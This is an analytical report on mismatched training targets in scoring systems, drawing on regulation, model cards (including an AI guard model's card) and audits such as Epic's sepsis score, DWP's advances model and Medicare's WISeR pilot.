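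If the electronics chain bought its hiring model from a provider in the EU, the provider would have to document both that the model predicts first-year sales and the assumption that sales represent job performance. That is much more than a model card requires. However, the Act doesn't specify what evidence would make the assumption acceptable, or explicitly require the provider to compare the label with a better measure. Providers of hiring, credit and insurance systems also generally assess their own compliance.

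The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to national authorities on request. The chain would receive only instructions for using the system. Rejected applicants could look up the system in a public EU database, where its entry gives the intended purpose and a brief description of the data and logic. The entry might mention only the stated target.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems like these, so the original date may no longer hold.

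### Bank files and insurance filings

US banks keep internal files on their models, which supervisors can inspect. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that shaped what goes into these files. It called for a clear statement of the model's purpose and a review by people who had not built it. It also called for banks to identify, justify and document any "data proxies" they used.

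A label that stands in for something else could count as a data proxy under the guidance. A bank could still treat default as the real target and see no proxy to justify, because the guidance was mainly meant to protect banks from the consequences of bad models, and default costs a bank money whatever caused it. If the bank buys a score from another company, its file also depends on how much the seller will disclose. The bank's staff and its supervisors can read the file, but independent researchers and borrowers cannot, and a rejected applicant receives only the adverse action notice.

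State laws generally forbid insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and insurers support their filings with data on claims and costs. In effect, the law already sets expected cost as the target. An insurer may have to show that credit scores predict claims, but usually not that claims reflect the damage customers suffer.

The public can read many rate filings, but often not the scoring models behind them. A model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which many states have followed in some form, requires insurers to file their credit scoring models but treats those filings as trade secrets. Texas makes the models public, but many car insurers there had not supplied theirs. Allstate's Maryland filing, though unusually detailed, did not disclose the retention model.

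### Source attributes in US health software

A requirement that has given American hospitals better access to information about the predictive tools in their record systems is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, runs a voluntary certification programme for health software. Certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. ONC (2024) revised the programme's criteria for "decision support interventions", the features that help clinicians make decisions.

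Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they offer, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score. Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will monitor it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applies to tools supplied as part of certified software. So a hospital that bought a score separately might get none of this information.

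The regulation's list includes neither the training label nor the reason for choosing it. Several attributes could still have exposed a score that predicts spending:

- *The value the tool produces as its output.* "Predicted medical spending over the next twelve months" would reveal the label immediately. "A risk score from 0 to 100" would not.
- *Validity in test data.* An accuracy figure means little unless the developer names the outcome the model predicted. A careful reader would look for that outcome, but a developer might report only an AUC.
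- *Known risks and limitations.* These would help only if the developer had already recognised the problem and chose to disclose it.
- *Fairness in test data.* This could mislead. A developer who checked calibration by race against spending would have reported a good result for the hospital score.

The list was more useful than a typical model card because it covered the tool's output, but a developer could comply with it without revealing the label.

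ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, ends the requirement on 28 December 2026. Developers will also no longer have to apply risk management to these tools under the programme. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule ends federal certification audits of how developers monitor models whose performance may drift.

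According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that when ONC first proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

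A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but removed the requirement. It did scale back other parts of its plan, eliminating 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed.

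ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a nurse responding to an alert has no time to read about training data. But the commenters have the better argument about the target. A tool predicts the same target for every patient, so one person on a purchasing committee who notices that the target is spending can protect all of them. Counting how often clinicians open the cards doesn't measure that benefit.

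The cost argument is hard to assess because the estimated saving of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, covers the whole rule, including all the deleted criteria. It doesn't separately measure how much the model cards cost or how much investment they discouraged.

The other rules would not fill the gap. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. A search for such inputs would not flag a score's use of spending as its target. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital would first have to discover that the score was treating patients unfairly.

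Nonalgorithmic also argues that the cards existed to reveal facts such as who paid for a tool and what interests it serves. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatment, and earn part of their pay from savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. The source attributes probably would not have revealed the payment terms, which are highly relevant to the operating objective. The funding attribute covers funding for a tool's development, not what its owner later earns from using it. The attributes also apply to software that developers certify for hospitals and doctors, while the pilot's review systems belong to Medicare's contractors.

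After 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to negotiate for it. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) provides sample contract clauses, a checklist to complete before buying a tool, and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Large hospital systems will probably get answers more easily, since a seller has more to lose by refusing them. A hospital that writes its own contract can also ask for the exact variable the model learned to predict and the developer's evidence that this variable measures what the hospital cares about, neither of which was on the federal list.

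## How can a reader find a mismatched target from the documents alone?

A reader who has only a model card, a sales brochure and perhaps a contract can often work out what a score predicts and whom that choice might hurt. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* provides the core of a method. Obermeyer and colleagues ask organisations to fill in a four-column table with each algorithm's name, its ideal target (the intended outcome), its actual target (the recorded label) and the risk that a difference between the two will cause bias. Four of their six examples are:

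| Algorithm | Intended outcome | Recorded label | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs, and benefit from the programme | Total cost of care | High: less money is spent on Black patients with the same need |
| Predicting no-shows at a clinic | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | High: barriers to access are unequal |
| Predicting the onset of disease | A new disease, such as heart failure | A bill to an insurer with the code for that disease | High: coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |
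| Grading arthritis on knee X-rays | How severe the arthritis is | How severe it looks to a radiologist | High: radiologists miss causes of knee pain that affect underserved groups |

The last column is a hypothesis that helps the organisation decide what to investigate first. All six examples are rated "High", so the table doesn't show what a harmless mismatch looks like.

### A reading procedure

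An outsider can fill in the same table by taking the documents in this order:

1. Find the decision that the score informs. Look for what happens to people with high and low scores, and whether places are limited.
2. Write down the intended outcome before reading about the data, for example by completing the sentence "A patient should get a place because...". It is easy to accept whatever the developer measured once you have seen it. If there are several reasonable answers, such as need and expected benefit, keep them all.
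3. Find the exact label, including its source and time window. "Risk" is not a label, but "total insurer payments in the 12 months after scoring" is. If the training section doesn't give it, try the performance results and the sales material.
4. Work out who or what produces the label, and ask whether access, enforcement or reporting differs between groups. Check how the developer treated people with no entry at all.
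5. Check what the performance figures compare the score with. If it is only the label, the figures contain no information about the gap between label and intended outcome.
6. Look for the operating objective in cut-offs, payment terms and marketing.

The first three steps come from the *Playbook*, although it identifies the label before the intended outcome and doesn't ask specifically for the time window. Its "risk of bias" column requires a judgement like the one in step 4, but the *Playbook* gives examples rather than instructions. Step 5 adapts its advice that organisations document performance on both the actual and the ideal target. The *Playbook* has no equivalent of step 6.

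Step 4 usually takes the most work. One of the *Playbook*'s partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetic patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. A common approach is to train a model on all patients to predict who will have a high blood sugar test result. This treats everyone without a result as if their blood sugar were low, including people who can't get to a doctor. The documentation might call the label "high blood sugar", and a reader would find the problem only by asking how missing results were handled.

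In an example from Coston, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to flag fraudulent benefit claims. The label recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so it included honest mistakes as well as fraud. A reader who asked how inaccuracies get into claims would soon think of people who find the forms hard to complete.

The decision can also change the label, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) describes the same problem in child welfare, where a model trained on observed outcomes can screen out the families most likely to benefit from services. The paper also supports the search for other objectives in step 6, because a model built for one goal may do worse than its test results suggest once an organisation's other goals are considered.

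### The "risk engine"

The *Playbook* gives a worked example from an accountable care organisation, a health system responsible for both its patients' care and its finances. The head of the population health team describes one of its algorithms as a "risk engine". When asked which variable the algorithm predicts, the team is confused and replies that it predicts risk and helps to find patients who need attention. The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts total medical spending over the next year.

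According to another conversation, the team uses the score to find patients whose health is likely to get worse, so that they can join a programme of extra help. The team fast-tracks patients with the top few percent of scores and screens out those with the lowest. The intended outcome is therefore a health need that extra help could address.

A reader can fill in the first three columns from the brochure and that conversation. The fourth requires knowing about the racial gap in American health spending, which, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, researchers had documented decades earlier. A reader who knows about the gap can infer, without examining any patient records, that bias against Black patients is likely.

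Step 6 raises a possibility the *Playbook* doesn't pursue. This organisation gains financially when its patients cost less, so it may have bought a spending forecast on purpose, and the care team may have started using it later for a different job. A reader with only the brochure couldn't tell whether the developer or the customer confused spending with need, and would also have missed the decision, which the team explained in person.

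### A guard model's card, line by line

In March 2026, NVIDIA released a guard model, which checks the text and images people send to an AI and the AI's replies. The model's public card, *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, is much fuller than most.

| Entry on the card | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use: deciding whether prompts and replies are "safe or unsafe" | The stated target is safety | Who might be harmed, and what happens to a flagged message |
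| Categories: the same list as an earlier NVIDIA model | The label is tied to a written policy | The definitions, which are in another document |
| Training data: about 86,000 samples, some of them synthetic | Part of the data did not come from real use | How much of it is synthetic |
| Labels: human annotators, plus two language models for some synthetic samples | The label is an opinion | Who the annotators were, their instructions, and how often they disagreed |
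| Languages: people wrote prompts in English, and Google Translate produced the other versions | The human-written prompts contain no original text in eight of the nine supported languages | Whether speakers of those languages checked the translations or labels |
| Test data: about 6,000 samples with the same labelling methods | A good result would show agreement with the same kind of label | The result on this test set |
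| Benchmarks: 12 named test sets | Scores for detecting harmful prompts (F1) run from 0.38 to 0.97 | Results by language, by dialect or by the group under discussion |
| Measures against unwanted bias: "None" | NVIDIA reports no attempt to reduce bias | Whether it looked for any |
| Groups tested for comparable outcomes: "Not Applicable" | NVIDIA reports no comparison between groups | Why it considers the question irrelevant |
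| Output: "safe" or "unsafe", with optional categories | The customer receives a verdict rather than a score | How NVIDIA weighed missed harm against false alarms |

The line about translation is the most informative. If a harmless English idiom becomes a threat when translated into Thai, the training data could label that threat "safe". This label error would affect Thai speakers but not English speakers. Translation also can't supply the insults that Hindi or Arabic speakers actually use, so the data may be unrepresentative. Both problems are only possibilities, because the other data sources may contain original text in these languages, and NVIDIA may have had the labels checked without mentioning it.

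Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote some of the replies in the training data and labelled some of the synthetic samples, and the guard model is a modified version of a smaller Gemma 3. If Gemma models tend to make the same mistake, such as reading a dialect as hostile, that mistake could appear in the examples, the labels and the finished model. NVIDIA's own test set would be a poor way to find it, because the labels came from the same methods. The outside benchmarks are a better check, though one of the 12 is NVIDIA's own dataset, which uses the same list of categories.

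"Not Applicable" is hard to defend for a model that classifies what people write to and about one another, but the entry doesn't show that the model treats any group worse. In the *Playbook*'s table, the intended outcome would be harm or a breach of the customer's rules, and the label would be a judgment, made by an annotator or a language model, about which of NVIDIA's categories apply. The risk of bias against people who write in languages other than English would be plausible, but its size is unknown. As for the operating objective, NVIDIA designs its models to run on its own chips, which suggests a commercial interest in wide adoption but not in any particular rate of flagging. The customer's objective is more relevant because the customer decides what to do with a flagged message.

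Google is more open about such limits in its *ShieldGemma model card*, warning that its training and test data might not represent real-world use and that the second version of the model is highly sensitive to how the user words the safety policy.

That second warning matters more as guard models become adjustable. NVIDIA's successor model, released in June, supports policies that customers write themselves, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026). Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that also supports customer-written policies and accepts one in plain language each time it runs. The developer's card can't fully specify the target for these products, so a reader would also need each customer's policy.

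### Which warning signs matter most?

A sign is strong if it is much more common among biased scores than among sound ones. On that basis, the signs rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. Outside research shows that people with the same intended outcome get different labels depending on their group. Medical spending is the clearest case.
2. The label is an earlier human decision of the same kind. St George's Medical School in London trained an admissions algorithm on its past admissions, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities, as Coston recounts.
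3. The label depends on someone getting access, being caught or being reported, but the reader has no evidence on whether this differs between groups.
4. The developer refuses to name the label, or describes it differently in different documents.
5. The card has an empty bias section, a vague target such as "risk", or accuracy figures for the label alone.

The signs in the last group are weaker evidence than they look, because they are so common. Nearly all the cards that Kadasi and colleagues examined lacked a section on bias, so a card without one is barely more suspicious than average.

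A mismatch looks more serious when the developer could easily have avoided it. The *Playbook* cites *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that required guards to be above a certain height and weight. The prison system said it needed strong guards, but it could have tested strength. Likewise, a label is harder to justify when the same database contained a closer measure.

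Some mismatches do not harm fairness. To estimate how often its guard model flags harmless material, NVIDIA ran it on three collections of exam questions, scanned documents and science diagrams, and labeled every item "safe" by assumption. A reader following the procedure would notice a mismatch between that label and the intended outcome, which is whether an item is actually safe. But nothing suggests that the few unsafe items, if there are any, would make one group of users look worse. The effect on the result is also small. The model flagged 5.8% of 5,188 document questions. If 1% of those questions were unsafe and the model caught them all, the true false-alarm rate would be about 4.8%.

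The opposite mistake happens when the documents are sound but an organisation uses the score for something else. A model card might describe a model that predicts missed appointments so that clinics can offer patients a lift. "Any missed appointment" is a good label for that purpose, because the clinic wants to find patients without cars, and a reader would rightly see no problem. But if a clinic uses the model to double-book the slots of patients who probably won't come, patients without cars who do get there are more likely to find another patient in their slot. The intended outcome has changed while the label has stayed the same, as in the *Playbook*'s row on no-shows. A reader could learn this only from the clinic's own procedures.

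A reader can't tell the size of the gap from the documents, even when they contain a strong sign of a mismatch. A reader could have predicted from the brochure and published research that the hospital score would disadvantage Black patients, but not whether the shortfall in spending was $100 a year or the $1,801 that the 2019 study found. Plausible reasoning can also fail when tested, as the Federal Trade Commission found with the idea that drivers short of money claim for more small dents.

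### Can a check be automated?

The *Playbook* says that no basic check can reveal that an algorithm has the wrong target, and that the only way to find out is for a human to state the ideal target and hold the algorithm to it. Coston's test seems to be a counterexample. It checks whether a score predicts acceptable outcomes better than a forbidden one, without using the intended outcome, and its calculations could run automatically on every new model.

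But a person still has to choose the outcomes. Coston requires the acceptable ones to reflect the intended outcome better than the forbidden one does, and nobody can judge that without some idea of the intended outcome. She also warns that a model can pass the test while predicting a poor stand-in, such as rearrest. The *Playbook*'s claim therefore holds only in the weaker form that an analyst can run the test with a short list of reasonable signs of success at law school instead of a precise definition.

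A current language model could read about the care programme and suggest need, expected benefit and avoidable emergencies as possible targets, perhaps more thoroughly than a busy committee, so the claim that a human must name the target is weaker than it was in 2021. Choosing among those targets still means deciding who should get help first, and the organisation is accountable for that choice.

Coston's test needs scores and outcomes, so a reader who has only documents can't run it. But the reader can still apply its central idea by asking the developer what the score should *not* predict. A developer who answers "how easily a patient can get an appointment" has identified the main problem with using spending as a label.

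### How well do people and language models spot mismatches?

No published study appears to measure how accurately people or language models detect mismatched targets from documents. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where reviewers use a checklist called PROBAST to judge whether studies of prediction models are likely to be biased. One of its four parts covers how a study defined and determined its outcome.

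Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, had six people independently apply the checklist to 42 papers on predicting skin cancer. The raters assessed 20 papers using only the published instructions, then trained, discussed their disagreements and wrote a manual before rating the other 22. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about the outcome rose from 0.54 to 0.78, and agreement on the overall rating rose from 0.07 to 0.48.

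The results for outcomes are encouraging, but melanoma is an easy case because it has an established definition and standard diagnostic procedures. In the final ratings, 37 of the 42 papers had a low risk of bias from the outcome. Raters would probably disagree more about "health need" or "toxicity". Kaiser and colleagues also point out that agreement doesn't prove the raters were right, since people who train together can learn to make the same mistake. Still, the improvement suggests that anyone using the six steps above should first work through a few examples from the same industry with other readers.

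A newer version of the checklist, PROBAST+AI, comes closer to testing for a mismatched target. According to *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes*, reviewers also judge whether a study's outcome measurements fit the aims of their review. Reviewers have begun to use language models for this work. For *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, reviewers used ChatGPT to find relevant passages and make preliminary judgements, then made the final judgements themselves. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, compared four language models on reports of clinical trials, a related task that doesn't involve judging whether a label suits a decision.

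Most research on documentation hasn't examined how readers can find a mismatched target. *MetaGAI* (2026) tests tools that write model cards, and its human and machine judges score the cards for faithfulness, relevance, accuracy, consistency and usefulness. A card that faithfully described a poorly chosen label could score well on all five. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues read published experiments on human–AI decisions to identify their proxy labels and other features. They found that most of the papers didn't explicitly discuss measurement error in the outcome, unobserved factors or the effects of treatment, so even expert readers had to infer some of what they needed.

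A proper test would start with scores for which somebody has already measured the gap. It should include scores whose gap differs between groups, scores whose gap doesn't, and scores whose label fits its purpose. Readers would see only the documents that existed before the measurement. They would name the label, the group most likely to lose and the direction of the error, and estimate the probability that the gap differs between groups. They would also need to be allowed to answer "not enough information", which would often be correct.

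*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) is a useful model for part of this. Its rules include whether an outcome could be measured differently between the groups in a trial, and it compares the evidence that language models cite with passages chosen by people. Requiring a quotation would likewise separate readers who found the label from those who guessed. Language models would need an extra precaution because their training data probably includes discussion of the hospital score. The researchers could alter names and details, or make pairs of cards that differ only in the label, with spending in one and chronic conditions in the other.

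The test should also include plenty of sound scores, because false alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose a reader catches 80% of biased scores and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If 10 of every 100 scores are biased, the reader will flag 8 of those and 18 sound ones, so more than two-thirds of the warnings will be wrong. At that rate, a warning would justify asking the developer for data but not accusing it of bias.

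## What have outside audits found that the documents did not show?

Auditors have to test a suspicion about a score on the deployed system, and what they can find depends on their access. Suppose an auditor can see only the outputs of the electronics chain's hiring score. The auditor can submit invented application forms and compare the scores. If an earlier graduation date on an otherwise identical form lowers the score by 8 points, the model treats older applicants worse. The auditor still doesn't know whether the cause is the sales label, a shortage of older people in the training data, or a real difference in how well people serve customers.

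Auditors can detect a wrong target from a model's outputs only if they can judge the intended outcome themselves. Researchers could test moderation services this way because a person can read a sentence and decide whether it is hateful. Auditors can't do the same for a model that scores job applications, because they can't tell from an application form how good the applicant would have been with customers.

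Auditors with access to data and outcomes can avoid this problem if the data include a second measure. With the chain's scores, sales records and customer ratings, they could draw the diagnostic chart and measure the gap, as researchers did for the hospital score that predicted spending.

The training code shows which label the model was trained to predict, and emails or contracts may reveal the operating objective, as Allstate's filing did in Maryland. But code can't show how well sales measure good service. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to a model's inner workings and to records of how its developers built it.

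### The UK's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to choose which requests a caseworker should check for fraud. In October 2025 this was the only such model DWP had deployed, with four others in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

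For years DWP disclosed little about the model. A minister told MPs that the department had no plans to publish details (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*). In December 2025 DWP released a public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which gives the output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. The record describes the target variable only as "based on historic Advances outcome data", so readers cannot learn the exact label from it. DWP withheld the description of the training data under a freedom of information exemption.

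The first figures came from an 11-page internal DWP analysis, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, requested and obtained. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP replied that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. A parliamentary committee then used the charity's evidence to criticise the department, which promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

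The resulting assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to a caseworker, and how often the caseworker then refused to pay. A value of 1 means the group's rate equals the comparison group's.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral rate | Share of referrals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
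| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred applicants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of those referrals came to nothing. An older applicant was therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to go through a check and then get the money. DWP accepts that the model is not working as well as it expected for some age groups and has said it will retrain it. (The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

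DWP classes the results for couples and for people who reported an illness as "good" because both ratios are below 1, regardless of how far below. The model referred couples only 17% less often than single people, but couples' referrals led to a refusal about a quarter as often. That gap in refusals is larger than the one that worried DWP among older applicants.

Both columns also depend on what counts as a correct referral. DWP describes these referrals in one place as advances that a caseworker "confirmed to be fraudulent" and in another as advances that a caseworker refused to pay, which could be different groups. Suppose caseworkers refuse 30 of every 100 referred UK nationals and 29 of every 100 referred non-UK nationals, but 10 of those 29 are honest people whose foreign documents were hard to verify. The refusal rates would be nearly equal, but the fraud rates would be 30% and 19%.

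Coston relies on press reports from 2024 for the claim that the label counted honest mistakes along with fraud. The official documents are consistent with this but don't confirm it. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the National Audit Office described a model trained on past claims and fraud referrals that flags possible "fraud and error". That wording would cover honest mistakes, such as misreading a question about rent. DWP could settle this by publishing the definition of its target variable, which would give fraudsters little help.

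DWP's main defence is that a caseworker makes every decision without seeing the score or knowing that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen low-risk requests, which should reduce the temptation to treat every referral as fraudulent. Both are real safeguards. DWP reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as a random sample, but that figure counts refusals as fraud. It also reports a median delay of one day for people who are flagged and then paid, which leaves out anyone a caseworker wrongly refused. The assessment covers age but no other protected characteristic, because fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had answered the department's equality questions.

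### Rotterdam opened its model, and Amsterdam tried to build a fair one

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation, and stopped in 2021 after its own audit office criticised the model. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, then obtained the model and its training data, and published its findings with *WIRED* in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

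The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective impressions of people. The journalists changed one input at a time and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, so the model had the selective labels problem. Rotterdam officials accepted that they could not rule out bias, and the city did not bring the model back.

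*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), which MIT Technology Review reported with Lighthouse and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that scored new welfare applications. The city chose a type of model that people can inspect, limited it to 15 inputs, and left out nationality and gender. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, who opposed the idea.

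The model's stated target was whether an application was worth investigating, a more modest target than fraud. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. In their tests, the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The difference shrank after they gave some training cases more weight than others.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was little better at finding the applications that deserved a check. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

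Reweighting made the error rates similar in one set of old investigations, which caseworkers had opened because something looked suspicious to them. It could not supply results for applicants they had never suspected, and many new applicants are like that. This does not show that a fair fraud model is impossible. A city that investigated a random sample first would have better labels, but it would also put more honest people through an investigation. Amsterdam's openness mattered because its documents described unusually careful development, and only the trial revealed how the model behaved.

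### Epic's sepsis score

Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, sells a score that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told customers that the score had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the score without access to the model's code, using the scores and medical records from 38,455 stays at the researchers' hospital, at the University of Michigan.

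The researchers found that Epic's sepsis score had an AUC of 0.63. At the cut-off they examined, the score missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and set off an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the score before using it and that the researchers had not done so.

Moving the alert cut-off could change the number of alerts, but not the AUC. The label may be the more important problem. Hospitals want a warning before doctors notice sepsis, but Epic's developers based the label on billing codes and on when clinicians acted. The inputs had the same weakness, since they included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis.

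Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using later Michigan records. When they excluded scores from after doctors had started to respond, the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Much of the score's accuracy came from predicting that a doctor had recognised sepsis.

By then Epic had already revised the model. The 2022 version, as the health news site STAT reported, used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The Michigan results therefore no longer describe the model used at hospitals that have switched. Neither study measured whether the old label was worse for some groups, though it would be if doctors recognised sepsis later in those groups.

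### A student lender in Massachusetts

State investigators can compel a company to hand over records that researchers would never see. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. According to her office, Earnest's underwriting model used a feature proxy, the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Her office also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions.

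The second allegation concerns the model's target. A model that learns from underwriters' past approvals predicts what an underwriter would have done, and a loan applicant cannot find this out. The state also said that some adverse action notices Earnest sent to refused applicants were inaccurate.

Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to test its models for unfair outcomes, which the state said it had failed to do. No court examined the evidence, so the state's account of the label remains an allegation.

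### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026, Medicare began requiring advance approval for more than a dozen treatments in six states, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Six technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that a request must meet Medicare's existing coverage rules and that a clinician must review every refusal.

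The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records in March. It released about 1,000 pages in September and over 800 more in October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes the October release. EFF lists contracts, payment terms, quality measures, status reports and letters to the companies among the documents. It had also requested tests of the companies' software for accuracy or bias, but it lists none. So the auditors had internal records but not the models or patient outcomes.

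CMS had already announced that the companies receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) puts the share at up to 20%, citing a news report. CMS says the payment is for reducing "wasteful, inappropriate care", but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that CMS calculates it from "requests that did not result in a paid claim" (quoted by Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Those requests could include appropriate treatments that never went ahead as well as wasteful ones.

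CMS also promised financial penalties for inaccurate decisions. In the programme's reporting guide, which was among the records, EFF found that low quality scores cut a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. If each refused treatment saves Medicare $5,000 and the company keeps 20%, it earns $1,000 per refusal. A company that correctly refused 100 requests would earn $100,000. If it also wrongly refused another 20, it would earn $108,000 even after the full 10% penalty.

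Other safeguards could remove that advantage. The company gets nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal, so nine successful appeals among the 20 would erase the gain. It also pays to review resubmitted requests, and CMS can expel it for frequent errors. The incentive to refuse too many requests is therefore strongest where patients and doctors rarely appeal. If some groups of patients appeal less than others, wrongly refusing them would be more profitable, though nobody has published data on this.

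In Texas, 62% of requests were approved on first submission, rising to 84% after review by physicians at Cohere Health, the state's contractor, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Nonalgorithmic instead attributes the 62% approval rate to the AI and infers that human reviewers reversed more than half of what it had not approved. It also presents the figures as coming from the released records, but the Post reported them in March, before CMS had given EFF any records.

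Of every 100 requests, then, 62 were approved at the first stage, 22 more were approved after a physician's review, and 16 were not approved. The 22 are 58% of the 38 requests not approved at the first stage, which matches "more than half", but they may not be reversals. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington State, says in its statement *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that the programme's rules allow AI to approve a request but never to refuse one. If Cohere's software follows that rule, it passed the 38 requests to a physician without refusing them.

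We also can't tell from the Texas approval rates whether the decisions were right. Critics compare them with the rates of private Medicare Advantage plans, which approved more than 92% of requests at least in part in 2024. But CMS picked the treatments WISeR covers because it suspected overuse, so we would expect a lower approval rate even from perfect reviewers.

Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, expects approval rates to improve as physicians become familiar with the documentation requirements, PYMNTS reports. That means the target, approval, depends partly on paperwork, while the intended outcome is whether the patient needs the treatment. Hospitals in Washington State told their association that they had added staff to cope. A patient at a small clinic that can't add staff might have the same need but a worse chance of approval.

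The companies' results also differed in ways that may have little to do with patients. EFF found that two companies together refused over 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS about a month before launch that it would approve everything until its software was ready. Anyone who later trains a model on those Ohio approvals will be using labels that were not based on medical judgement.

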